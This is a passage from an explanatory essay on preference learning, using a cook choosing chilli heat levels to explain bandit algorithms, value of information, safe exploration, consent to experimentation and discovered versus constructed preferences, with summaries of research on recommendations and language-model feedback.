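| 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1% |

The cook serves level 3, although level 2 has the better average. If she rates level 3 a 5, its total falls to 7.6 and the cook goes back to level 2.

This method limits how often the cook serves a bad level. Suppose the bonuses are wide enough that every true average lies within one bonus of the observed one. The cook serves a bad level only when its total is at least as high as the best level's total, which is no lower than the best level's true average. The bad level's true average can therefore be lower by at most twice its own bonus, which shrinks each time the cook serves that level. For scores between 0 and 1, the textbook sets the bonus at $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$, so the cook serves a level with gap $\Delta$ at most about $8\log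 T/\Delta^2$ times and loses at most about $8\log T/\Delta$ on it.

**Thompson sampling** uses random draws instead of a bonus. William Thompson proposed it in his 1933 article on medical trials, and Russo and colleagues write that academics largely ignored it until recent articles showed how well it performed. The cook keeps a probability distribution for each level's true average. Each evening it draws one plausible average from each distribution, serves the level with the highest draw and updates that level's distribution with her rating. The last column of the table shows the result for a cook that starts with no opinion about the averages and treats her ratings as normally distributed. The probability that the cook serves a level equals the probability, given the evidence, that the level is the best one. In the example with three options, these probabilities are 82 per cent for the first,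 almost zero for the second and 18 per cent for the third. A later method, information-directed sampling, takes into account how much a dinner would teach the cook about the other levels, which UCB and Thompson sampling do not.

The four methods compare as follows when the cook doesn't know the gaps. "Fixed problem" means her averages stay the same as the horizon grows. "Worst case" means the least favourable set of averages for each horizon.

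| Method | Regret on a fixed problem | Regret in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or epsilon-greedy with constant $\varepsilon$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Explore-then-commit | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ falling like $t^{-1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| UCB | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ |

The worst-case rate for Thompson sampling comes from *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). When the horizon goes from one year to ten, $T^{2/3}$ grows by a factor of 4.6, $\sqrt{T}$ by 3.2 and $\log T$ by 1.4. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses UCB and Thompson sampling as baselines, notes that epsilon-greedy with this schedule doesn't benefit from an easy problem, because the schedule is the same however far apart the options are. These rates leave out constant factors,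 which can matter more than the rates over a month of dinners. They also assume that her averages are fixed, which may not have been true of the comics readers in Leqi and colleagues' tests of several such algorithms.

### What no method can beat

In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret on a fixed problem must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) states their result as

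$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\log T}\;\ge\;\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu(a)}{D(a)},$$

where $a^*$ is the best option and $D(a)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly ratings of option $a$ reveal that its average is not $\mu^*$. The theorem covers only methods that do reasonably well for every possible person. Without that condition there would be a trivial counterexample, a cook that always serves level 2. It has no regret with this person and a great deal with anyone who hates chilli.

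For normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 2, $D(a)$ is $\Delta^2/8$, so each level contributes $8/\Delta$ to the sum. Level 4 contributes 1.6, level 0 contributes 2.7, level 3 contributes 4 and level 1 contributes 8, for a total of 16.3. Level 1 makes up about half of the total because she likes it almost as much as her favourite, so the cook has to serve it many times to be sure it isn't the best. In the long run, each tenfold increase in the horizon adds at least 37 points of regret.

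The worst-case limit is higher. Whatever method the cook uses, some set of averages makes its regret at least of the order of $\sqrt{KT}$. To see why, suppose that one of the $K$ options is better than the rest by a small gap $\epsilon$. The cook needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ trials of each option to find it, which add about $K/\epsilon$ to its regret. This regret grows as the gap shrinks, until the gap is so small that the job ends before the cook can find the best option. Regret is therefore largest when the cook is just about to find that option as the job ends. This happens at a gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$, where $K/\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt{KT}$.

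The two limits are compatible because the gap that causes the most regret depends on the number of dinners. For any one person the gap is fixed, so with enough dinners the cook will find that person's favourite, and regret will then grow slowly.

### Fewer trials through order and other people's tastes

Both limits treat the options as unrelated. Heat levels are ordered, though, and if a person's enjoyment has a single peak, finding it is a unimodal bandit problem. Combes and Proutiere (2014), in *Unimodal Bandits*, proved that the logarithmic limit then includes only the neighbours of the best option. In the example these are levels 1 and 3, so the total falls from 16.3 to 12. Level 0 drops out because it can only be her favourite if level 1 is better than level 2, and the cook is already testing that. The saving is modest with five levels because the two neighbours already made up most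 of the total. It could be larger with a hundred levels, since the best one would still have only two neighbours.

Combes and Proutiere also found a method, OSUB, that reaches this limit when each trial either succeeds or fails. With OSUB, the cook finds the level with the best average so far, compares it only with the levels next to it, and serves whichever of them has the highest upper confidence bound. At regular intervals, the cook serves the leading level regardless of the bounds, to keep its average reliable. If level 3 overtakes level 2, the cook starts considering level 4 and stops considering level 1.

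The test of OSUB used 17 simulated options whose success rates rose in steps from 10 to 90 per cent and then fell back to 10. The figures below are the numbers of successes lost, calculated from the paper's reported ratios.

| Method | After 1,000 trials | After 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 208 | 323 |
| UCB restricted to the leader and its neighbours | 59 | 108 |
| OSUB | 40 | 54 |
| Line search | 251 | 2,501 |

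Just restricting UCB to neighbours removed about two thirds of its regret. Surprisingly, the line search did worse than a method that ignored the order, even though it is related to the binary search that needed so few questions when the person never made mistakes. It follows a sampling plan fixed in advance, so it may keep trying poor options after the evidence against them is clear. Combes and Proutiere found that it was worthwhile only when there were nearly as many options as trials.

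If a diner likes her food either plain or very spicy, and likes medium spice less, a cook who adjusts the spice in small steps and keeps only the changes she prefers can get stuck at whichever of the two extremes she likes less.

Data from other people can save trials even when the options have no order. The cook turns their ratings into a starting belief about this person's ratings, and Thompson sampling can use that belief from the first evening. The belief is more informative when people differ less. If people's average ratings for a level have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across the population, and one person's ratings of that level have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the starting belief carries as much information as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ of her own ratings. With $\sigma=2$ and $\tau=1$, that equals four dinners at every level, and she would have lost 44 points while the cook collected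 those ratings. With $\tau=3$, it equals less than half a dinner per level.

A confident starting belief can also keep the cook from finding out that she is unusual. Suppose other people give level 4 an average of 2.5, with $\tau=1$, and the cook already knows that she gives level 2 about a 6. Under Thompson sampling, the cook would then serve level 4 about once in 4,000 dinners, even if she would give it a 9. This happens because the normal curve gives almost no probability to someone loving very hot food. If the starting belief reserved a few per cent for such people, the cook would try level 4 fairly soon. As the textbook warns, the agent may not know the true distribution of tastes in the population.

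### When the person only compares

If the person tastes two dishes and picks one, the cook learns which she prefers but never sees a rating. This is called a dueling bandit problem. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) defines an option's gap as the probability that she would prefer the best option to it, minus one half. The regret for an evening is the average of the two dishes' gaps, since she has to eat both. The best option is the one she would prefer to each of the others more than half the time. It may not exist, because a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

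Because of the averaging, a cook that collects comparisons has no regret only when both dishes are level 2, and then it learns nothing from her choice. To keep learning, it has to serve at least one worse dish. A cook that collects ratings doesn't have this problem, because it can serve level 2 every evening and keep refining its estimate of level 2.

A tasting of levels 1 and 2 loses half a point, the average of 1 and 0. If she chooses between them on the same noisy impressions that produce her ratings, she picks level 2 about 64 per cent of the time, and the cook needs roughly 50 tastings to separate this from an even split by two standard errors. Those tastings lose 25 points, compared with 32 points lost over the 64 dinners it took to learn the same thing from ratings. Comparisons are therefore slightly better, although the cook has to prepare 100 dishes. They would do better still if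 part of the noise came from her mood, which affects both dishes on the same evening.

The standard methods also apply to comparisons. The cook counts how often each level has beaten each other level, calculates a confidence interval for every pair, and uses these intervals to choose the next pair. Five levels make ten pairs, but a hundred options make 4,950, so each pair gets few answers. Wang and colleagues think this is why dueling bandits have seen little practical use and why interest in them has faded. They propose counting a comparison between two options as partial evidence about similar options. The cook does something similar when it assumes that levels 2 and 3 can't be very different. In both cases, misjudging the similarity brings in wrong evidence.

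### Exploration on a video platform

Nobody can calculate regret on a large platform, because the true averages are unknown. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that methods with lower regret in theory may not do better in practice, where feedback is noisy and delayed. Working on a short-video service with billions of users, they asked whether it was worth showing people new or little-watched videos whose appeal was still uncertain.

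An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of the service, can't show whether exploration is worthwhile. The downside appears immediately, because people often engage less with uncertain recommendations. The benefit takes months to appear and reaches both groups, because if exploration in one group uncovers a good video, the system will start recommending it to the other group too.

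Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos. The system recommended videos as usual to one group, and for the other it reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had collected a set number of positive reactions, and the experiment counted only the reactions it received after that. In the exploring group, 119 per cent more videos earned over 100 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000 rose by 48 per cent and the number that passed 10 million by 54 per cent.

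To test whether users benefit from having more such videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users kept falling over that period. They infer that a larger stock of discoverable videos would make more users satisfied. That is plausible, but hiding videos people already watch is not quite the opposite of finding new ones, and they expect the benefit to level off at some point. Whether a user counts as satisfied also depends on a model that predicts how people would answer a survey.

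A third, more direct experiment used a form of Thompson sampling to rank videos for 0.3 per cent of traffic for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the age of the video, and users reacted positively to 1.25 per cent more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so in this case exploration produced a net benefit within weeks.

The platform has an advantage over the cook because when it shows a dull video to one viewer, it learns something that improves recommendations for thousands of others, so the time wasted per person is tiny. The viewer who sat through the video may get nothing from it. The cook's diner has to try every experimental dish herself, but she also benefits from what the cook learns.

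### Collecting comparisons to train language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a large scale by showing people two answers to the same request, and train the model towards the answers they prefer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat this as a dueling bandit problem and distinguish two situations. When a chat service asks its own users to compare answers, both answers should be good because the users came for help, so regret is the right measure. When a developer pays annotators, it wants the best final model for a fixed number of labels, so even an awful answer is worth showing if the comparison is informative. A sauce company with a paid tasting panel is in the same position as this developer.

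Liu and colleagues' system, SEA, uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a set of reward models, which predict how highly people will value an answer. The models learn from the same comparisons but start from different settings, so where they disagree, there is still little evidence. The language model drafts several answers to a request, and SEA picks one reward model at random and takes the answer that model scores highest. For a chat service, SEA chooses the second answer in the same way. For paid annotators, it chooses the answer for which the reward models disagree most about how it compares with the first.

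They tested SEA on summarising texts, with language models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons to reach the same quality as a system that compared two of its own drafts. The two ways of choosing the second answer worked as intended. The version for chat services gave the best answers during training, and the version for annotators produced the better final model more quickly. Choosing pairs purely for their uncertainty gave the worst answers during training and a final model that fell between the other two.

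Not every form of active selection helped. One earlier method saved many comparisons with the smallest model but almost none with the largest. The "annotator" in the main experiments was a reward model that always labeled the same pair the same way. People are less consistent, so the savings with human annotators could be smaller.

More recent work also tends to count questions instead of regret. Pădurean and colleagues' 2025 system returns a single answer after a few comparisons, so the quality of the rejected drafts doesn't matter. Zhao and Jun's 2026 advice to label near-ties doesn't depend on how good the two answers are either. Wang and colleagues tested their dueling method on both recommendations and language models' answers, and describe its results as competitive.

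A thousand annotators who each answer once don't get bored or repeat their earlier answers from memory, so their responses are closer to independent than one person's would be, but their tastes differ. Suppose six out of ten tasters always choose mild curry over hot, and the other four always choose hot. Mild wins 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a utility gap of 0.4, just as if all ten were nearly indifferent. More labels from new tasters would only make the 0.4 more precise. To discover the two groups, the company has to record who gave each answer and ask the same people more than once.

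## When a question is worth its cost and which trials do harm

Asking the same people again takes more of their time, which the agent can justify only if their answers might change what it does. Suppose the cook is 80 per cent sure that a person's ideal heat is level 2, and gives levels 1 and 3 a 10 per cent chance each. It could ask her to taste levels 1 and 3 and pick one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if she picked level 1, the chance that it is her ideal would rise to 18 per cent, and the chance for level 3 would fall to 2 per cent. The cook can expect to gain 0.09 bits of information. But level 2 would still be the best dinner to serve whichever dish she picked, so the tasting by itself is worth nothing.

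The value of information is the expected gain in later decisions from knowing an answer, before subtracting its cost. If $r$ is her response, $a$ an option and $u(a)$ its utility to her, the value for one later decision is

$$\sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid r]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a)].$$

The first term is the utility the cook can expect to provide if it hears her answer and then serves whatever looks best. The second is the utility it can expect to provide without asking. The difference is never negative, because the cook can always ignore the answer, and it is zero when the same option looks best after every possible answer.

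The less certain cook gave ideals of 1, 2 and 3 equal chances. Without a tasting, it would serve level 2, which misses her ideal by 0.67 levels on average. If she first chooses between levels 1 and 3, the cook can serve the one she picked, and the average miss falls to 0.49. The tasting therefore saves 0.17 levels at each later dinner. On the evening of the tasting, however, the two dishes miss her ideal by an average of 1 level, which is 0.33 more than level 2 would. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

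| Pair of levels | Information gain (bits) | Value per later dinner (levels) | Cost of the tasting (levels) | Later dinners needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | never |

Levels 1 and 3 tied with levels 0 and 4 on information gain. Once the cook counts the cost of the trials, levels 1 and 3 are clearly better, and a cook with only five dinners left should not try levels 0 and 4 at all.

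A question that has no value by itself can be useful as part of a series. The cook that was 80 per cent sure of level 2 would switch to level 1 if she chose it over level 3 four times in a row. A series of four tastings therefore has some value, but only 0.02 levels per later dinner, and it would take more than five months of dinners to make up for the tastings. Most programs evaluate one question at a time because the number of possible series grows too quickly to evaluate them all.

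### When the best offer is also the best question

Suppose a restaurant offers a diner two dishes and she eats only the one she prefers. The restaurant wants the pair to include something she will enjoy tonight, and it wants her choice to help it plan her next visit. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under certain conditions these aims don't conflict, because the best set of options to recommend is also the best set of that size to ask about, measured by the value of the answer.

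In the chilli example, suppose again that her ideal is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, but that she always picks the dish closer to it and chooses at random when the two are equally close.

| Pair offered | Average miss of the dish she picks tonight | Average miss of the next dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 and 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
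| 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Offering levels 0 and 4 is as informative as offering any other pair, but it leads to a much worse dinner. The restaurant never needs to offer them, because the pairs that are best for tonight are just as useful for next time.

The proof turns a question into an offer. If she picked level 0 over level 4, the restaurant would serve level 1 next time, and if she picked level 4, it would serve level 3. The restaurant could instead offer levels 1 and 3 tonight. She would then choose between these dishes herself, and do at least as well as if the restaurant had chosen for her based on one answer. Any question can be converted this way into an offer that is at least as good for her tonight as the question would have been for her next dinner. Any offer is also at least as useful for her next dinner as it is for tonight's, since the restaurant can serve her choice again.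 So no question can improve her next dinner more than the offer that is best for her tonight.

The best set of options to offer often differs from the set of options that look best individually. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give the example of a shop where half the customers are video editors, who care only about processor speed, and half are travellers, who care only about battery life. Two of the four laptops are moderately good at both and have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each. But a customer offered these two gets an average utility of only 0.6 from the one she picks. If the shop instead offers the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life, every customer finds one worth 1.0 to her.

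The result can also save a lot of computing. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that finding the most valuable question directly took two weeks in a test with 506 products. A method that starts with a set and repeatedly applies the conversion from the proof took a twentieth of a second, although it doesn't always find the best set.

The result holds exactly if the person always picks what she likes best, and in a slightly weaker form if she makes mistakes at a constant rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, where mistakes are more common between similar options, the best offer is only close to the best question. For pairs, it falls short by at most 0.28 units of utility, a gap so small that she would pick the better of two options that far apart only 57 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to the next question, so it doesn't show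 that a series of best offers would be the best series of questions.

It also assumes that a set is worth as much as the option she picks from it. This is true for laptops on a web page, where looking at the wrong one takes her a few seconds. It is false for the cook's tastings, because she has to eat both dishes. If the cook serves levels 1 and 3, the dishes are an average of 1 level from her ideal. Serving only level 2 reduces that to 0.67 but teaches the cook nothing, so the cook again has to choose between serving a better dinner and learning what she likes. Comparing two chatbot answers is somewhere in between, since the user has to read both but uses only one.

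### When the agent never sees the reward

In the previous section, the cook received a rating with every dinner, but a real cook might have to interrupt the meal to get one. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an agent that can learn how much a person values its actions only by asking her. They call this the bandit alignment problem.

In their test case, each option leads to one of two outcomes. Imagine that every dish comes out either fierce or gentle, because chillies vary, and that the cook can taste which it is. If a dish comes out fierce with probability $\phi$, and is worth $\theta$ to her when fierce and $1-\theta$ when gentle, its average reward is

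$$\phi\theta+(1-\phi)(1-\theta).$$

The cook can learn $\phi$ by cooking, but not $\theta$. A dish that comes out fierce nine times in ten has an average reward of 0.82 for someone with $\theta=0.9$ and 0.26 for someone with $\theta=0.2$, but the cook sees no difference in the kitchen. To learn about $\theta$, it has to give up a turn of cooking to ask her about the dish, and she says yes with probability $\theta$. A turn spent asking scores −1, whereas no dinner scores below 0.

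Asking at fixed intervals makes regret grow in proportion to the number of turns. A cook that asks once a week loses at least 52 points every year, even after it has learned everything useful.

Exploring first and exploiting afterwards has the same problem for a different reason. However long the cook explores, there is some chance of ending with the wrong favourite. The cook then loses a little at every later dinner and never discovers the mistake. In Jeon and Van Roy's simulations with 16 options, an agent of this kind that explored for 3,200 turns, or 100 for each dish and each question, still often missed the best option, and so did one that explored for 16,000 turns.

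This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ regret of explore-then-commit in the previous section, because the cook there explored for longer when it expected to serve for longer, whereas Jeon and Van Roy fix the exploring period in advance. An agent that knows its horizon could avoid linear regret by extending this period. Their result about fixed intervals also doesn't apply to an agent that asks at ever longer intervals.

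Thompson sampling fails more completely because the agent never asks. It chooses each action with the probability that this action is the best, and asking can't be the best action when it scores −1 and every dinner scores 0 or more. The agent therefore never learns what she likes, and its regret also grows linearly. Upper confidence bound methods fail in the same way because they too select only actions that might have the highest reward.

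Information-directed sampling can choose an action for what it teaches. At each turn, the agent calculates a ratio for every way it could randomise between its actions:

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this turn})^2}{\text{expected information gain}}.$$

It then uses the mixture with the lowest ratio, which never needs more than two actions. Suppose the dish that looks best has an expected regret of 0.2 and gives 0.005 bits of information, while a question has an expected regret of 1.8 and gives 0.2 bits.

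| Plan for this turn | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the dish | 0.20 | 0.005 | 8.0 |
| Ask the question | 1.80 | 0.200 | 16.2 |
| Ask with probability 7%, otherwise serve | 0.31 | 0.019 | 5.2 |

The cook should ask about one time in 14. Later, when it knows her better, serving the dish might have an expected regret of only 0.02 and the question might give 0.05 bits. Serving the dish every time then gives the lowest ratio, so the cook stops asking until its estimates change, without needing a preset schedule.

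Jeon and Van Roy prove that an agent with $|A|$ possible actions, including questions, has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per turn eventually approaches zero. But with 16 dishes and 16 questions, the bound takes more than 20 billion turns to fall below one point per turn. The simulations are more encouraging. Across 10 randomly generated problems, regret grew roughly like $T^{1/2}$, the usual rate for a bandit problem in which the agent sees its rewards. Jeon and Van Roy think this is the true rate but have not proved it.

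They intend the argument as a criticism of how companies train AI models, collecting human feedback first and then releasing a model that no longer explores. Repeating this cycle on a fixed schedule doesn't help in their simulation, but the simulated person's preferences never change there. If real users' tastes or tasks keep changing, old answers become less useful, and regular questions may be worth asking.

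### Counting the later uses of an answer

An agent that values each question only by its benefit to the current task can repeatedly skip questions that would be worth asking over many tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that book travel, shop and arrange meetings for the same person over many months. Suppose asking whether she prefers an aisle seat has a cost of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. At each booking, asking appears to lose 0.10, so the agent never asks. If it asked once and stored the answer, the total benefit would equal the cost after three bookings and exceed it by 0.05 after four.

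Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, adds up these later gains. If knowing a preference raises the score on the $k$th task by $g_k$, and asking about it costs $c$, a question asked after task $t$ is worth

$$E[g_{t+1}+g_{t+2}+\dots+g_T]-c.$$

Answering a question takes effort and risks revealing something personal about the person. To estimate how much a question would help, the agent works through three sample tasks of each kind, such as choosing a hotel or reserving a table. For each possible answer, it checks whether it would choose differently and how much better the choice would be. It multiplies the average improvement by the number of such tasks it expects, then asks the questions with the largest gains relative to the effort and risk.

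Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 simulated users. Each had 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start, and a score between 0 and 1 for every task. Net utility is the total score minus the weighted costs of asking.

| When the agent asks | Questions per user | Net utility over 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 |
| About everything it doesn't know | 13.5 | 4.92 |
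| About what a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| When the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| When future tasks justify it | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| With perfect knowledge of the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything did worse than never asking. Letting a language model choose the questions was hardly better, partly because the model asked about every attribute that had no effect on any task. Counting future tasks, rather than only the current one, gave a small advantage of 0.09 that narrowly missed statistical significance.

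The difference was clearer over 20 tasks. Of the unknown preferences that were worth asking about and within the agent's question budget, 34.4 per cent were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. An agent that valued only the current task learned 5.1 per cent of these, while one that counted future tasks learned 80.3 per cent. For users who had such preferences, counting future tasks raised net utility from 13.46 to 13.73, a significant increase.

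The 80.3 per cent figure partly reflects asking too much. The agent with perfect knowledge acquired only 44.9 per cent of the same preferences, yet achieved a higher net utility. It also never asked a question until a task came up in which it could use the answer. So instead of asking a new user about everything she might someday want, an agent can wait until she first books a flight, as long as it then considers how useful her answers will be for later flights too.

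When Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's forecast of upcoming tasks with the assumption that every kind of task was equally likely, net utility stayed almost the same. They suggest that their artificial tasks may have been too regular for forecasting to help, or that the small language model they used was bad at forecasting.

Because the users were simulated, the researchers also set the cost of each question themselves. A real person may answer vaguely, change her mind, or find the fourth question of the day much more annoying than the first, and each of these would reduce the value of asking.

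### Trials that do more than waste a dinner

In all these calculations, a good dinner later can make up for a bad one now. That is reasonable for a bland curry, but not for a dish that sends her to hospital, because she might die, and even if she recovers, no number of good dinners would make the trial acceptable.

Even a merely unpleasant trial can end the relationship. Suppose one dinner at level 4 would reduce her enjoyment by 5 points and give her a 10 per cent chance of dismissing the cook. If 300 dinners remain, and each is worth 1 point more to her than what she would eat otherwise, the risk of dismissal adds an expected loss of 30 points. An agent that counts only the 5 points will explore far too boldly. The risk is greatest at the start, because she has had few good dinners and has little reason to stay, but that is also when an answer would be useful for longest. Viappiani and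 Boutilier make a related point about shopping sites, where a customer can leave at any moment, so every page should show her something she is likely to want.

Departures also distort what the agent learns. Suppose a sauce company sends a very hot sample to 100 subscribers, of whom 60 like it and 40 hate it. If half of those who hate it cancel, 60 of the remaining 80 subscribers, or 75 per cent, like the sample. A survey of them would overstate the sample's popularity and give the company a reason to send even hotter sauces.

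One way to avoid dangerous trials is to rule them out before learning begins. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) did this in the three-person study of step length described in the opening section. Engineers calculated a library of gaits in advance, under physical constraints meant to produce stable walking, and the algorithm could choose only from this library. After each gait, the wearer said whether she preferred it to the previous one, and she could suggest a change, such as a longer step. The algorithm increasingly tried gaits close to those she had liked, because it aimed to find a comfortable gait rather than map all the uncomfortable ones.

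A walking gait has many features besides step length, and ten settings for each of six features make a million possible gaits. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) searched only a small part of this range at a time. In each round, their algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the gait that currently looks best. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose a gait from that line or from those the wearer has already tried or suggested. In simulations with six features, it found good gaits within about 20 rounds when it could use suggestions as well as comparisons.

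They then tried it with six able-bodied people, adjusting the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two angles of the pelvis. Most preferred gaits that scored well on a measure of dynamic stability, which allows the body to be briefly off balance during a step, as in ordinary walking. One person's preferences fitted static stability better, in which the body stays balanced throughout, so a designer who relied on the majority would have given this person the wrong kind of gait.

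The results may not apply to the exoskeleton's intended users, who have limited use of their legs. They may notice different kinds of discomfort and be less able to recover from a stumble. The library also contains only a small fraction of the ways in which people walk, according to Tucker and colleagues, so it may not include a wearer's favourite gait.

The agent can also start from an option it knows to be safe and extend the range gradually. Suppose the person rates her discomfort at spice level 2 as 2 out of 10 and doesn't want it to go above 6. If the cook knows that one more level never adds more than 3 points, level 3 can't exceed 5 and is safe to try. She rates it 4, so level 4 could be as high as 7 and the cook never serves it, even if she would have rated it 5 and liked it best. This method depends on the assumption about how quickly discomfort rises, which may be wrong for her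 if it comes from other people. It is also useless for a peanut allergy, where the first small step may be dangerous, so the cook has to ask.

### Comfort as a limit

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) treats discomfort as a limit that the agent has to discover, rather than as one more thing to weigh against others. In its example, a car can already measure progress towards its destination but has to learn which ways of driving its passenger finds acceptable. It has to find the best option within her limits while asking her as little as possible. The algorithm therefore concentrates on questions whose answers could change which option it picks. If a manoeuvre would be slow as well as uncomfortable, the car doesn't need to find out exactly how uncomfortable it would be.

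In a driving simulation, this took far fewer questions than the alternatives. The learned limits also held up better in new driving situations than preferences that the researchers had included in the reward. To see why they might, suppose the cook subtracts 2 points from a dish that is painfully hot. This keeps painful dishes off the menu as long as they are at most 1 point tastier than the others. But if a new painful recipe is 3 points tastier, the cook serves it and hurts her, whereas a limit on pain would have ruled it out.

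A limit allows no exceptions, though some people would accept a little pain for a wonderful meal. This method also aims to make the final choice acceptable, but some options tested along the way may not be. That hardly matters if the passenger can judge a drive by watching it on a screen, but if she has to sit in the car, the search needs limits too.

### Consent to being experimented on

An agent that explores sometimes gives a person something other than what it believes is best for her. A doctor who did this in a clinical trial would need her consent. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) ask what should happen when a system runs such experiments automatically and on a large scale. They consider the question urgent because people may depend on these systems for transport or healthcare, and they doubt that some of the usual safeguards would work.

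The case for consent is strongest when a trial burdens one person to benefit others. A viewer who sits through a dull video to help a platform decide whether to show it to other people has done a little unpaid work without agreeing to it. The risk may also matter more to her for reasons the system can't detect. A dinner that is slightly too spicy is a minor nuisance to most people, but not to someone with a stomach ulcer or an important meeting the next morning.

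It is harder to say what she should consent to, because the agent chooses each trial based on earlier responses and nobody can give her a list in advance. She would learn almost nothing from a clause in the terms of service that permits any experiment. Asking her before every dinner would be tiresome, and might change her response by warning her that the dish is unusual. A standing agreement could avoid both problems. For example, she might allow one experimental dinner a week, never above level 3 and never before a working day, and be free to withdraw at any time. She would have to agree only once, so the effort would be spread over many trials, as with the seat preference. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent obtain consent before asking personal questions and let people see, correct and delete what it has stored.

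The main objection to requiring consent is that not exploring also harms people. A cook that settles on level 1 and never discovers that she prefers level 2 makes all her later dinners a little worse. She never agreed to that either, and she has no way of noticing it. The harm is probably greatest for people with unusual tastes, because the agent's starting belief describes them least accurately. In medicine, if doctors never compare two treatments, patients may keep receiving the worse one for decades.

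This objection shows that an agent should often explore, but not that it may do so without asking. It also applies more strongly to the cook than to the video platform. The cook's employer benefits from the trials herself, so she would probably agree to them if someone explained this, and asking her takes little effort. If she still prefers a year of mediocre curry to a month of experiments, that is her decision to make. On the platform, one viewer's refusal would hardly affect what the system learns, so it could let her refuse. If many people refused, the platform would learn mainly about those who don't mind experiments, and its recommendations might become worse for everyone else. It could try to persuade people to take part by offering something in return, such as a lower subscription price.

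## Preferences discovered by trying and preferences made by it

Even when the person has agreed to experiments, the cook assumes that she had a favourite heat level before the first dinner. Every calculation so far has also assumed that she knew what it was. But someone who grew up on plain food may not know how much chilli she likes. She may have to learn it from the same dinners as the cook, or she may have no favourite until somebody makes her choose.

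In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have definite tastes but have to learn them through experience. A discovered preference existed before the trials. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed a rival view, that people often have no preference until a question or a choice leads them to form one, called a constructed preference. Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, bases this view partly on experiments in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked. In the best-known case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. If they were reporting a ranking they already had, the way of asking shouldn't matter.

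The two accounts make different predictions about repeated trials.

| | If she discovers her taste | If she constructs it |
|---|---|---|
| First responses | Unreliable, because she is guessing | Easily swayed by a price, a label or the other dishes on offer |
| Later responses | Settle as she learns what she likes | Settle as she keeps to her earlier answers |
| Two similar people who start with different offers | End with the same favourite, if both try everything | Can end with different favourites |
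| What more trials tell the agent | What she would have liked all along | What the first few trials led her to like |

Both accounts predict that her responses will settle, so a cook that sees her ordering level 2 every week can't tell which one is true of her.

### Learning one's own taste

Researchers can't easily study how people discover their tastes, because they don't know what those tastes are. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, avoided this problem by giving people artificial tastes. They had 646 people play an online shopping game with ten invented fruits. For each player, the software set each fruit's value between 50 and 80 points but showed only a rough guess. The guess could be wrong by up to 25 points for some players and up to 49 for others. Bread was always on sale and was worth 65 points. In each round, a player saw a random selection of the fruits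 and could buy three or six items, depending on her income in the game. Once she had bought a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. At the end, the researchers paid her according to her points.

| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
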